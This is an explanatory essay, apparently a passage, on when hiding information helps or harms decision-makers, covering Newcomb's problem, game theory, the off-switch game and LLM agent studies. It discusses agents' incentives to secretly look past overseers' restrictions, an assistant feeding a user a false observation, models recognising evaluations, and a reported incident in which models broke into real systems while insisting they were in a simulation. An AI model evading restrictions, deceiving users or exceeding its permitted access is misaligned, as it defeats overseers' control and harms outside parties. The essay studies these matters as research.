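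Some defenders of the evidential theory have tried to avoid the problem by suggesting that an agent about to take one box already knows what it will do, so the act provides no further evidence about the money. If the agent recalculates at that point, it will take both boxes, as a causal agent would. Skyrms replies that recalculating is a way of using free information, so the evidential agent may expect it to turn out badly and refuse to do it, just as it refuses to look in the box.

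A causal theorist can also object that keeping the box closed doesn't put money in it. But if the predictor is as accurate as Skyrms assumes, evidential agents who never look will be much richer on average than those who do. Whether a restriction has this effect depends on its timing. If the predictor knows that the box will stay closed, it can put the million in. If an overseer unexpectedly closes the box after the predictor has filled it, the agent just gives up $1,000 by taking one box.

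### Later selves with different priorities

An agent may also avoid information because it disagrees with what its later self will do. Suppose someone will decide tomorrow whether to eat a dessert that gives an immediate pleasure of 4 and later does harm that is equally likely to be 6 or 12. Today they give the pleasure and the harm full weight, but tomorrow, with the dessert in front of them, they will count the harm at half its size.

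Without a label, tomorrow's self expects a harm of 9, counts it as 4.5 and refuses the dessert. If a label shows that the harm is 6, tomorrow's self counts it as 3 and eats the dessert, which today's self considers a loss of 2. If the label shows 12, tomorrow's self still refuses. Reading the label therefore leaves today's self worse off by 1 on average, so today's self would give up as much as 1 to have it removed.

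Tomorrow's self, however, would find the label useful. Half the time, it allows a dessert with a net value of 4 − 3 = 1, so reading it is worth 0.5 to tomorrow's self. The agent will therefore support an overseer who removes the label today, but may look for the label tomorrow.

Such an agent still wants some information. If the harm were equally likely to be 2 or 16, tomorrow's self would read the label and eat the dessert only when the harm was 2. Today's self would approve, since it would gain 2 half the time, making the label worth 1 on average.

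The classic example is Odysseus, who knows that the sirens' song will make him steer for the rocks or jump into the sea. To hear it safely, he restricts what his crew can observe by blocking their ears with wax, and restricts what he can do by having himself tied to the mast. Bradley and Steele describe him as playing a game against a future self whom he doesn't control. Skyrms considers a version in which the song changes what Odysseus believes. Odysseus expects to stop believing that the rocks are dangerous, but this doesn't make him any less afraid of them now. Ramsey's diagram requires his present belief to be the average of the beliefs he expects to have later, and in this case it isn't.

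These cases arguably involve two agents, so they aren't exceptions to a theorem about a single agent. But that distinction is little help to an overseer, who has to deal with one system whose priorities change.

### Signals that the agent misreads

Even an agent with stable priorities can lose by learning if it interprets evidence badly. In an example from Pettigrew, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those colors, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The agent can then take a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't.

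Suppose the agent considers only the content of the owner's statement. Either statement leaves two colours that seem equally likely, so the agent expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 points from the gamble and always accepts. It actually loses a third of a point on average. An agent that also considers why the owner made the statement will realize that "teal or ochre" always means ochre. It gambles only after hearing "rose or teal", for an expected gain of ⅔ × 0.5, or a third of a point.

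Ahmed and Salow present a case that is harder to fix, based on an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the position down only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. So a glance always makes the agent two-thirds confident of the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even.

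Suppose a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays $1. An agent that hasn't looked gives each a probability of one half and doesn't bet. An agent that looks will always buy the losing bet. If it knew which three positions its glance had left open, it could infer that the hand was at the middle one. But Ahmed and Salow assume that its eyesight isn't good enough for it to know which three they are.

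Their description of the case is controversial because some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that a principle depending on it is less secure than it appears. Another objection is that an agent can't act on evidence it doesn't know it has. They answer with an ancient story about a dog that tracks its quarry to a fork with three paths. After smelling nothing on two of them, it runs down the third. The dog acts sensibly on its belief, although it doesn't know it has one.

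A glance could also make the agent most confident of the middle position. If it gave that position a probability of 80%, looking would be a good idea. Ahmed and Salow respond that the problem remains, if the bets are suitably priced, as long as each neighbouring position has a probability above 25%. That condition would hold for someone whose guesses were right one time in three and never off by more than one position.

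In both examples, hiding the signal helps the agent. An agent that understands its own weakness won't look for the signal, but one that doesn't may. Suppose the ordinary investor trusts a forecast to be right 80% of the time when it is really no better than a coin toss. The investor would pay up to 3.2 for the forecast, but acting on it yields 14 × 0.5 − 8 = −1 on average. Hiding the forecast therefore improves the investor's average result by 1, while giving the investor a strong incentive to get it back. The most the investor would pay to undo the restriction still equals the loss it expects from the restriction, but not the actual loss.

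### Hidden costs

Defenders of the theorem often say that in apparent exceptions, learning has a hidden downside. Wheeler calls this defence part of Bayesian folklore and disputes it, but it does work for some cases. Bradley and Steele imagine someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk, when a friend offers to reveal the murderer. The information is free, but it makes reading the book less enjoyable. Once we subtract the lost enjoyment, the theorem gives the right answer. The same is true of learning about one's own surprise party.

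The defence doesn't work for the two urns. Winning the bet pays 3 and losing it pays −1 whether or not the agent knows the urn, so there is no lost enjoyment to subtract. The defence fails for the cautious investor and the unmarked clock for the same reason. In Newcomb's problem, looking is evidence that the opaque box is empty, but it doesn't change what is in the box. The dessert is a borderline case, since we could count tomorrow's bad choice as a harm of reading the label, but reading it does no harm to someone who can't get at the dessert. We could instead define free evidence as evidence that an agent wouldn't pay to avoid, but Bradley and Steele point out that this makes the principle true by definition.

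The two kinds of case differ in whether the agent would still avoid the information if it could commit to a choice in advance. The reader would still refuse to hear the murderer's name, because knowing it spoils the book whatever they do next. The agent with the urns could commit to betting and then look without any loss. The cautious investor could commit to declining, and today's self could lock the dessert away. An evidential agent could commit to taking one box, provided the predictor took account of the commitment.

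Ahmed and Salow use a similar idea to replace the theorem with a principle they think nobody should dispute. A rational agent, they say, will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free, even if it doesn't learn the answer itself. The person with poor eyesight could program a computer to read the clock and buy the winning bet, which would gain 40 cents every time. Using the computer can't be worse than choosing without it, because the person could program it to do the same thing whatever it reads. An agent that refuses to look at a fact may therefore want a machine to act on it, so an overseer who wants to keep the fact from influencing the agent's actions has to hide it from the machine too.

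## When other agents respond to what an agent knows

The agents in the last section avoided information because of how they themselves would use it. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer can also be worse off for having information if other agents know it has the information and change their behaviour in response. The value-of-information theorem doesn't cover cases where others respond this way.

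Suppose a card is equally likely to be red or black. Ann guesses its colour aloud, and then Ben guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. The game comes from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003), and *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) repeats it.

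If neither has seen the card, Ben should contradict Ann, because an even chance of $6 is worth more than a certain $2. Each of them then expects $3. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. The middle two rows below are a new calculation:

| Who has seen the card, as both players know | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Only Ann | $2 | $2 |
| Only Ben | $1 | $4 |
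| Both | $2 | $2 |

When only Ann has seen the card, Ben copies her guess. She can't profit by lying, because they get $2 each whenever they agree. Seeing the card therefore makes her $1 worse off.

If Ann looks in secret, Ben still contradicts her, so she names the true colour and gets $6 every time. Her knowledge is worth $3 to her, and Ben's reaction to it takes away $4. Ben reacts to what he believes, so if he wrongly thinks that Ann has looked, he copies her and she gets $2, just as if she had looked openly.

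For a lone agent, the loss from a restriction equals the most the agent would pay to undo it. Ann, however, would pay up to $1 to have the card covered in front of Ben before she sees it, and once it is covered, she would pay up to $3 for a secret look. An overseer who covers the card makes Ann better off but also gives her a reason to peek. The overseer also has to let Ben know, because if Ben still thinks Ann can see the card, he will keep copying her and covering it won't help.

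### Early news and insurance

Early information can also prevent people from insuring each other. Two farmers know that a storm will ruin one of their harvests, with equal chances for each. The surviving harvest will be worth 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of their income. If they agree in advance to share the surviving harvest, each gets 50, for a utility of 7.07. If they learn whose harvest will survive before they can agree, that farmer has no financial reason to share. Without an agreement, each farmer has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5.

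Now suppose that, before the farmers sign anything, a forecast tells them both whose harvest will fail. The lucky farmer no longer has a reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is only 5. If they can't protect the crops, the forecast's only effect is to prevent the insurance. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971).

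A farmer who got the forecast in secret would do better, refusing to share when their own harvest was safe and agreeing when it wasn't, for an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 7.07 = 8.54. The other farmer's would fall to 3.54. But if the other farmer knew about the forecast, they would take any offer to share as a sign of a bad deal and refuse, and both would be back at 5. People can therefore have a strong private incentive to learn facts whose discovery leaves the group worse off.

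The harm depends on when the forecast arrives. Farmers who have already signed a binding insurance agreement lose nothing from it, and a forecast early enough to save the crops could be worth more than the insurance. An overseer can protect the insurance by delaying the forecast until the farmers have signed, without hiding it permanently.

### When more information is safe

Ann's gain from her secret look fits a general result in *The Positive Value of Information* (Neyman, 1991) that a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same can't end up worse off in equilibrium. The others behave the same way whether or not the player has the extra information, so the player is like a lone agent facing a fixed environment. Neyman objects to the usual comparison between a game in which a player is informed and one in which it isn't, because these are two different games. He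 instead treats them as parts of one larger game in which the others are uncertain whether the player is informed, and the result holds in that larger game.

Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ann has looked at the card, and that she otherwise guesses at random. Contradicting her is then worth 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 to him, so he still does it. She gets $6 if she has looked and expects $3 if she hasn't. If Ben thinks the chance is above one third, he copies her, and she gets $2 whether or not she has looked. Whatever Ben believes, looking never leaves Ann worse off, but she can get less in both cases if he suspects that she has looked.

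Extra information also can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, even if the opponent knows the player has the information. In equilibrium, each player gets exactly the most it can guarantee itself against any opponent. More information can't lower that guarantee, because the player can ignore the information and use its old strategy. The card game isn't zero-sum. As long as Ben hasn't seen the card, Ann can guarantee herself only $2, whether or not she looks. The third dollar depends on Ben contradicting her, which she can't force him to do.

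Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend a theorem by Pęski that ranks arrangements of information in zero-sum games, much as Blackwell ranked signals for a single agent. Arrangement A is at least as good for a player as arrangement B in every zero-sum game exactly when we can turn B into A by improving that player's signal, garbling the opponent's, or both.

The third safe case is a team whose members all receive the same payoff. If one member learns more, the team can still follow its old joint plan, so its best plan can't get worse. Bassan and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which a single combination of payoffs is best for everyone. That combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. This guarantee doesn't extend to players who disagree about which result is best, as Ann and Ben do. For any such range of possible payoffs, Bassan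 and colleagues can construct a game in which some player would rather have everyone less informed. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that players will settle on the best equilibrium, so even a team needs to coordinate to benefit.

A player can also earn less than a worse-informed rival without being harmed by its own knowledge. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes a game in which two players decide whether to invest in a project whose quality is equally likely to be −1, 2 or a middle value, here 0.75. A player who invests gets the project's quality if the other invests too, and 1 less if not. A player who stays out gets 0. One player knows the quality. The other receives a good report if the quality is 2, a bad one if it is −1, and either with equal probability if it is 0.75.

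In the only equilibrium, the informed player invests unless the quality is −1, and the other player follows the report. The informed player therefore invests alone half the time when the project is middling. It averages 0.75, while the other player averages 0.79 with less information. But if the informed player lost all knowledge of the quality, it would invest every time and average only 0.08, so its information raises its average by 0.67.

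### An assistant that defers less when the human sees more

Better information can change which member of a team makes the decisions, even though it can't lower the team's best attainable payoff. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a simple model of an AI assistant and a human. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or refuse the action. It wants whatever the human wants but doesn't know what that is. The human does know, so the assistant can always do as well by waiting as by acting alone.

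Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, change the game so that each player may see something the other can't. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human can see which version of an operating system is running, while the assistant can see whether it has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and both players get these payoffs if the code runs:

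| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the code doesn't run, the human and the assistant both get 0. Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. Under the best policy, the assistant always waits, and the human approves version 2 and refuses version 1. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Once the human can see the full version number, they can approve the code on 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0, which avoids the loss of 5 with code B. If the assistant still waited every time, the expected payoff would be (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or 7/6. But waiting with code A gives a total of −2 + 3 = 1 over the three versions, whereas always running it gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The assistant should therefore run code A immediately and wait only when it has code B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3.

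Better information for the human raises the payoff by a third and halves how often the assistant defers. When the assistant does wait, the human can now infer that the code is type B. An overseer who required the assistant to wait every time would reduce the expected payoff by 1/6.

Hiding information from the assistant can also make it defer less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, and may introduce new ones. Only the programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert, and again the six cases are equally likely:

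| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can see how many bugs there are should act at once if there are many and otherwise wait, so that novices can accept and experts can refuse. Its expected payoff is 11/6. If the assistant can't tell "some" bugs from "many", it should wait only when there are few and act at once otherwise, which lowers its expected payoff to 10/6. The restriction makes the assistant less useful and leads it to act without permission when there are "some" bugs, where it previously would have asked.

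An assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer to one who knows nothing more than it does. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, letting the assistant send messages can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which an assistant with three possible observations always defers if it can't send messages, seldom defers if it can choose between two messages, and always defers if it can choose among three.

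The rule that information never lowers the payoff also requires the human to consider why the assistant is asking. If the human ignores this, giving them better information can reduce the payoff. The model is also limited to a single decision by rational players, where asking does not itself lower the payoff, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples arise in practice. Less deference is not necessarily bad, since it raises the payoff in the game, but it becomes a concern if that payoff leaves out something the human cares about.

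### An assistant that hides things from the person it helps

In the off-switch game, neither player can change what the other sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant that can limit what the human sees, and ask whether it would ever do so when it shares the human's goals.

In one hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, which is software for running programs on graphics chips. Only some versions work with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones but can't tell the user, although it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove all those that won't work. If two versions are available and only one works, a user with no other clues chooses correctly half the time from the full list and every time from the filtered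 list.

The assistant helps the user by removing information, which seems to contradict the single-agent theorem. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing between an action and a policy. As a single action, removing an entry gives the user less information than leaving it there. But a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the filtered list which versions work, which the full list doesn't show. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with the human's observations. In some games, however, every optimal pair includes individual actions that interfere with them.

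The assistant needs such actions only because it knows something that it can't communicate. If it has no private information, or can freely tell the human everything it knows, some optimal pair of policies doesn't use them. In a simulation where a human chose among five products, an assistant with no private information lowered the average payoff with each product it hid. As the assistant's private information increased, hiding more products became worthwhile, though hiding too many wasted what the human knew.

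The theorems, unlike the simulation, assume that the human plays optimally. If the human makes mistakes, an assistant may have reason to interfere even at the level of its whole policy. Suppose someone must choose between two settings. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual reveals which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary reveals only which is better. In the standard model that Emmons and colleagues use, people make more mistakes when their options differ little in value. With the manual, the person often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1, and the expected payoff is 3.86. With the summary, the expected difference is always 4, and the expected payoff is 3.93.

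An assistant may also interfere with what a human observes to learn about the human. In another example, an assistant needs to know whether a user prefers computers built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, but both available machines are built for ordinary processors. If the user picks the better machine, the choice doesn't reveal that preference. The assistant can find out by giving the user a false observation that makes one machine look as if it were built for graphics chips. It wouldn't need to do this if the user could tell it their preference.

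### An adviser that cannot commit to silence

An AI can harm someone it is trying to help even if it doesn't hide anything and makes no mistakes. In October 2026, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, described a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker who doesn't know which. An AI whose goal is to maximize the defender's payoff can see the defender's strength and publicly prove it. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first:

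| What the attacker does | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stays away | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

With the AI present, if the defender is strong, the AI proves it and the attacker stays away. If the AI says nothing, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender's expected payoff is therefore ½ × 3 − ½ × 10 = −3.5.

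If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing, the attacker would learn nothing from its silence and would choose a minor attack, so the defender's payoff would again be 2. If the AI can't commit, the attacker won't believe a promise of silence, because once the AI sees that the defender is strong, it can raise the defender's payoff from 2 to 3 by breaking the promise.

Private advice can have a similar effect. In a second game by Mattsson and colleagues, a defender who doesn't know which of two states is true gets a payoff of 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the state, the payoff falls to 2, because the attacker expects the defender to know it and changes its own action. The payoff would be 4 if the defender knew the state and the attacker didn't suspect it.

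In the first game, hiding the defender's strength from the AI could replace the missing commitment, because an AI can't prove what it doesn't know. If the attacker could verify the restriction, the defender's expected payoff would rise from −3.5 to 2. But the AI would still have a reason to look in secret. It could then prove the defender's strength if the defender was strong and otherwise say nothing, which would raise the expected payoff to 2.5. This works only while the attacker attributes silence to ignorance. By a new calculation from the same table, the attacker responds to silence with a major attack if it thinks the chance of a secret look is above two thirds, so the restriction protects the defender only if the attacker is confident enough that the AI will obey it.

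### Hiding a fact from one player

When players have opposing interests, weakening one strengthens the other. In an example from Mattsson and colleagues, a treasure is in one of two places, and each of two players searches one place. A player who finds the treasure alone gets 1 and the other gets 0; otherwise, each gets ½. If both know where the treasure is, they get ½ each. Hiding the location from one of them lowers that player's expected payoff to ¼ and raises the other's to ¾.

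An overseer who can only make public announcements may still be able to favour one side by choosing which facts to reveal. In another of their games, two of the four possible states matter only to the defender's choice, and the other two matter only to the attacker's. The defender gets ½ on average if the overseer always announces the state or never does, and ¾ if the overseer announces it only when the defender can use it.

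Hiding a fact from one member of a team can't raise the best payoff the team can attain, but it gives the other members a reason to compensate. They might pass on the information, filter what the member sees or take over the decision. Restricting only one member may therefore lower the team's payoff only slightly while shifting the decision to someone else on the team.

The effects of hiding information are harder to predict in the card game, which is neither a contest nor a team effort. Suppose both players can see the card. Hiding it from Ann alone lowers her expected payoff from $2 to $1 and raises Ben's from $2 to $4. Ben would then pay up to $2 to keep her from seeing it, which gives the overseer an ally in enforcing the restriction. Hiding the card from Ben alone changes nothing, because Ann's guess reveals it and he can copy her. If the card is hidden from both players and both know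 this, each player's expected payoff rises to $3, but each would gain from secretly looking.

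## Whether present AI agents gather information as the theory predicts

An agent's incentive to gather information is different from its ability and its habits. The incentive is what the agent could gain from knowing a hidden fact, and the theorems in earlier sections calculate this gain. Ability is what the agent can find out and work out when it tries, and habit is what it does by default. A cook may have good reason to check a patty's temperature and know how to use a thermometer, yet never take one out of the drawer. An ideal planner gathers information whenever doing so is worthwhile, so its habits follow from its incentives. For present AI agents, researchers have to measure all three.

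### Why planning to find out is hard

Nobody can compute the ideal plan for most realistic problems. Finding the best policy for a POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Every known exact method can take exponentially longer as problems grow.

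Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2006), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, give two reasons why planning is hard when an agent can only partly observe its environment. In a problem with n states, a policy has to cover every point in an (n − 1)-dimensional space of beliefs. The number of possible histories also multiplies at each step. In the tiger problem, three actions and two sounds give six possibilities per step, or more than 60 million histories after ten steps.

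Keeping track of a belief is much easier than planning with one. According to Pineau and colleagues, a robot could already update a belief over a million states in real time, while exact planning seemed infeasible beyond a few dozen states. So an agent with limited computing power may be good at interpreting the information it receives but bad at deciding what information to look for.

Their own method works out the best plan for a selection of beliefs and reuses those plans for other beliefs, which lets it handle about a thousand states. But the selection can hide the benefit of gathering information. In the tiger problem, a planner that considered only even odds would never work out what to do after hearing the tiger twice on the left, so the only plan it would find is to listen forever.

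### What training rewards

Language-model agents don't solve Bellman's equation. They learn some of their behaviour from human text and some from reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tended to lead to reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell note in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) that common reinforcement learning algorithms don't inherently account for the value of information. An agent therefore learns to probe through reinforcement learning only if probing led to reward during training.

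That reward can be for success at the task alone. But the agent must then try the probe and use the answer well before it can learn that probing is worthwhile. In the version of the tiger problem where the agent can walk away for a reward of 0, an agent that listened once and then opened the door that seemed safe would lose 7.5 on average. It might learn to walk away, even though listening until it had heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other would earn 5.2 on average.

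Lidayan and colleagues describe how an ideal agent would explore, using a model called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent doesn't know the rules of its environment, and its state includes everything it has seen so far. If V(s, h) is the best expected future reward in physical situation s after history h, and h₀ is the history at the start, then:

value of information = V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)

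The value of information is the extra reward it later makes possible. In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where each meal gives a reward of 21. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of -5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. Suppose a meal of that food gives 50, the bush is otherwise empty, and going back gives another -5. With a discount factor of 0.99, exploring has an expected discounted total of about 2,319, compared with 2,100 for staying. With a factor of 0.9, the totals are about 174 and 210, so a caterpillar this impatient should never explore.

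Engineers often encourage exploration more crudely, by adding a bonus for observations that are new or hard to predict. This can leave an agent stuck in front of a television that flips channels at random, because the agent can never predict the next picture. What it learns there has no value by the definition above, whereas finding that part of a maze is empty has positive value because it narrows the search, even though the agent gets no reward for it. A bonus for predictable observations can instead leave an agent staring at a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

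An agent trained with a novelty bonus may investigate a hidden fact that is irrelevant to its task. The bonus in effect changes the agent's goal, so an overseer who calculated the value of information from the task alone would wrongly predict that the agent would ignore the fact.

Lidayan and colleagues offer a way to keep the bonus from distorting what the agent finally learns. They choose a function φ that scores the agent's history, for example by counting the places it has visited, and pay a bonus of γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁) at each step. When we add up the discounted bonuses over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

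total bonus = γᵀφ(h_T) − φ(h₀)

If φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero over a long run, which leaves the same total for every policy. The bonus can still guide the agent early on, but the agent can't gain indefinitely from collecting it. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the proof also requires that φ never decrease as the history grows.

People may be closer to the ideal than agents with simple novelty bonuses. Lidayan and Acerbi (2025), in *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering*, gave people a task in which some sources of information were more likely than others to lead to rewards. In preliminary results, a model based on the value of information predicted their behaviour better than models of intrinsic curiosity did.

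### Hiding a fact that the agent could look up

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, tested whether language models look for the information they need. In one task, which directly tests a restriction on observation, an agent has to arrange coloured blocks into a target stack, using blocks from the table and from an inventory. The agent knows what the inventory holds in the basic version of the task, while in the other version it doesn't know but can look.

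An ideal agent would lose little from this restriction, since looking uses only a few of the 100 steps allowed. Fang and Ke compared existing planning methods with their own, InfoSeeker, which prompts the model to plan some actions purely to gather information, summarize the results, and only then plan the task. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Planning method | Gemini Flash 2.0, inventory known | Gemini Flash 2.0, inventory hidden | GPT-4o, inventory known | GPT-4o, inventory hidden |
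|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 68 | 22 | 54 | 20 |
| LLM3, revising its last plan | 76 | 6 | 80 | 4 |
| LLM3, starting afresh | 86 | 0 | 56 | 4 |
| InfoSeeker | 82 | 62 | 84 | 34 |

With the older methods, agents nearly always lost most of their success when the inventory was hidden. Their incentive to look was the same in every case. With Gemini, InfoSeeker recovered most of the loss without changing the model, so the model could already find and use the missing information but did not routinely do so under the older methods.

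Telling the agents that they might be missing information wasn't enough. When Fang and Ke gave the other methods the same description of the uncertainty, none completed more than 28% of the tasks with the inventory hidden. In a separate comparison, an ordinary planner reached 42% after 310 steps. Summarizing past attempts added little, while an instruction to seek information raised success to 82%. The complete method reached 72% after 135 steps, so the probes saved more steps than they used.

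In other tasks, Fang and Ke changed how the agents' actions worked without telling them, so a robot might move right when told to move left. One LLM3 agent kept ordering "forward then right" although the robot went backward and left every time. InfoSeeker tried all four directions first and then planned with what it had learned. The largest improvement in success rate, from 6% to 80%, came with Gemini on a task where a robot arm always missed its target by the same distance. With GPT-4o, success on the same task rose only from 12% to 22%.

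Seeking information didn't always help. When the agents had to build several stacks and the inventory was hidden, GPT-4o completed 26% of the tasks with InfoSeeker and 50% with the better LLM3 method. Fang and Ke also found that the summaries sometimes contained misleading conclusions, which could hurt the plans based on them. Their tests were small and handmade, and both models are now well behind the best available, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The first column of results with the inventory hidden is still useful, because an overseer who tested that restriction on an LLM3 agent would have seen success fall to almost nothing, yet a different prompt around the same model would have undone most of the effect.

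### When to ask the user

An agent can also gather too much information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that can ask a user questions before acting, with a penalty for each question. Their method applies the value-of-information formula directly. The language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want and simulates the answers to each possible question. The assistant then asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting its penalty, and acts when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty.

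Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. The main alternatives were to ask a fixed number of questions, or to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives had been tuned for each condition. It also adjusted to the stakes. Because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, the assistant kept asking about the disease after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

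Simply telling the model to ask questions when it needed to worked better than never asking, but it was inconsistent and did worse than the more structured methods. Decisions based on the model's own estimates were therefore better than those it made when left to judge for itself.

The rule did less well when questions were expensive. For Gemini on a mixture of the animal and disease tasks, the average scores were:

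| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At a cost of 0.20, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An assistant with accurate probabilities would do at least that well on average, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers, though chance may explain some of it. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. The rule's other simplification, looking only one question ahead, can't explain the excess questions. It would lead to too few questions, because it misses those that are useful only in combination.

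These results also depend on someone supplying the possible questions and a penalty for asking each one. Deciding what to ask in an open conversation and estimating how much a question annoys a real person are harder.

### Information that a model has but doesn't act on

Information is useful to an agent only if it affects what the agent does next. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether three open-weight models made bad decisions because they lacked information or because they failed to use it. In one task, an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares and could see only the four squares next to it, though it kept a record of those it had already seen. The models often went back and forth between the same squares, and the smallest did so on 81% of its runs.

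Luo and colleagues trained a linear formula to rank possible moves from a model's internal activity. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the formula picked the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated online shop, the formula was right and the model wrong in about 40% of cases, and the reverse was true in roughly 10%.

A formula trained on correct answers can extract a ranking from information that the model never used to rank anything, so these figures alone don't show that the model itself had identified the better move. To test this, Luo and colleagues altered the models' internal activity. Pushing it in the direction that the formula reads had little consistent effect. A second method, based on how the activity naturally changes when one option becomes better than another, raised success on the grid from 14% to 30%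 for the smallest model and from 59% to 68% for the largest. The models could therefore use the information, though most of the failures remained.

The measure doesn't test whether the models value probing, because it treats every unseen square as open and gives no credit for a move that reveals an obstacle. In the shop, the largest model explored too much. It averaged a score of 0.29, compared with 0.51 for the smallest, partly because it often browsed until its 15 steps ran out without buying anything. The gap remained when the limit was 30 steps.

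If an agent ignores a piece of information, hiding it doesn't hurt the agent's performance. An overseer who tested a restriction on such an agent could conclude that the information was unimportant. If the agent were later changed so that it used what it sees, the same restriction would hurt its performance and give it a reason to undo the restriction.

### Whether a model is being tested

Developers often try to hide from a model that they are testing it, because they want to know how it will behave in real use. Models frequently consider the possibility anyway. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

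This score doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real use. A model that suspected a test in every situation would score 100%, but its suspicion would have no mutual information with whether it was being tested. To measure the ability, we would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real use.

It also does not show that the suspicion changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate measure that Anthropic published for the same model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity were connected with a specific choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

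A model can suspect a test without probing, that is, without acting to find out whether the situation is real. The wording of a task or an artificial-looking scenario may be enough, and either can substitute for an explicit "test" label. The two figures above don't distinguish suspicion based on such cues from probing, and both remain possible when the label is hidden.

Real incidents provide evidence of both. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about exercises in which its models were supposed to attack simulated computers. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic studied three models in depth:

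- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence said that it was, but the model concluded that it was dealing with a replica of the entire internet. It later realized its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode, the model usually carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 had strong evidence that its surroundings were real but repeatedly described them as a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.
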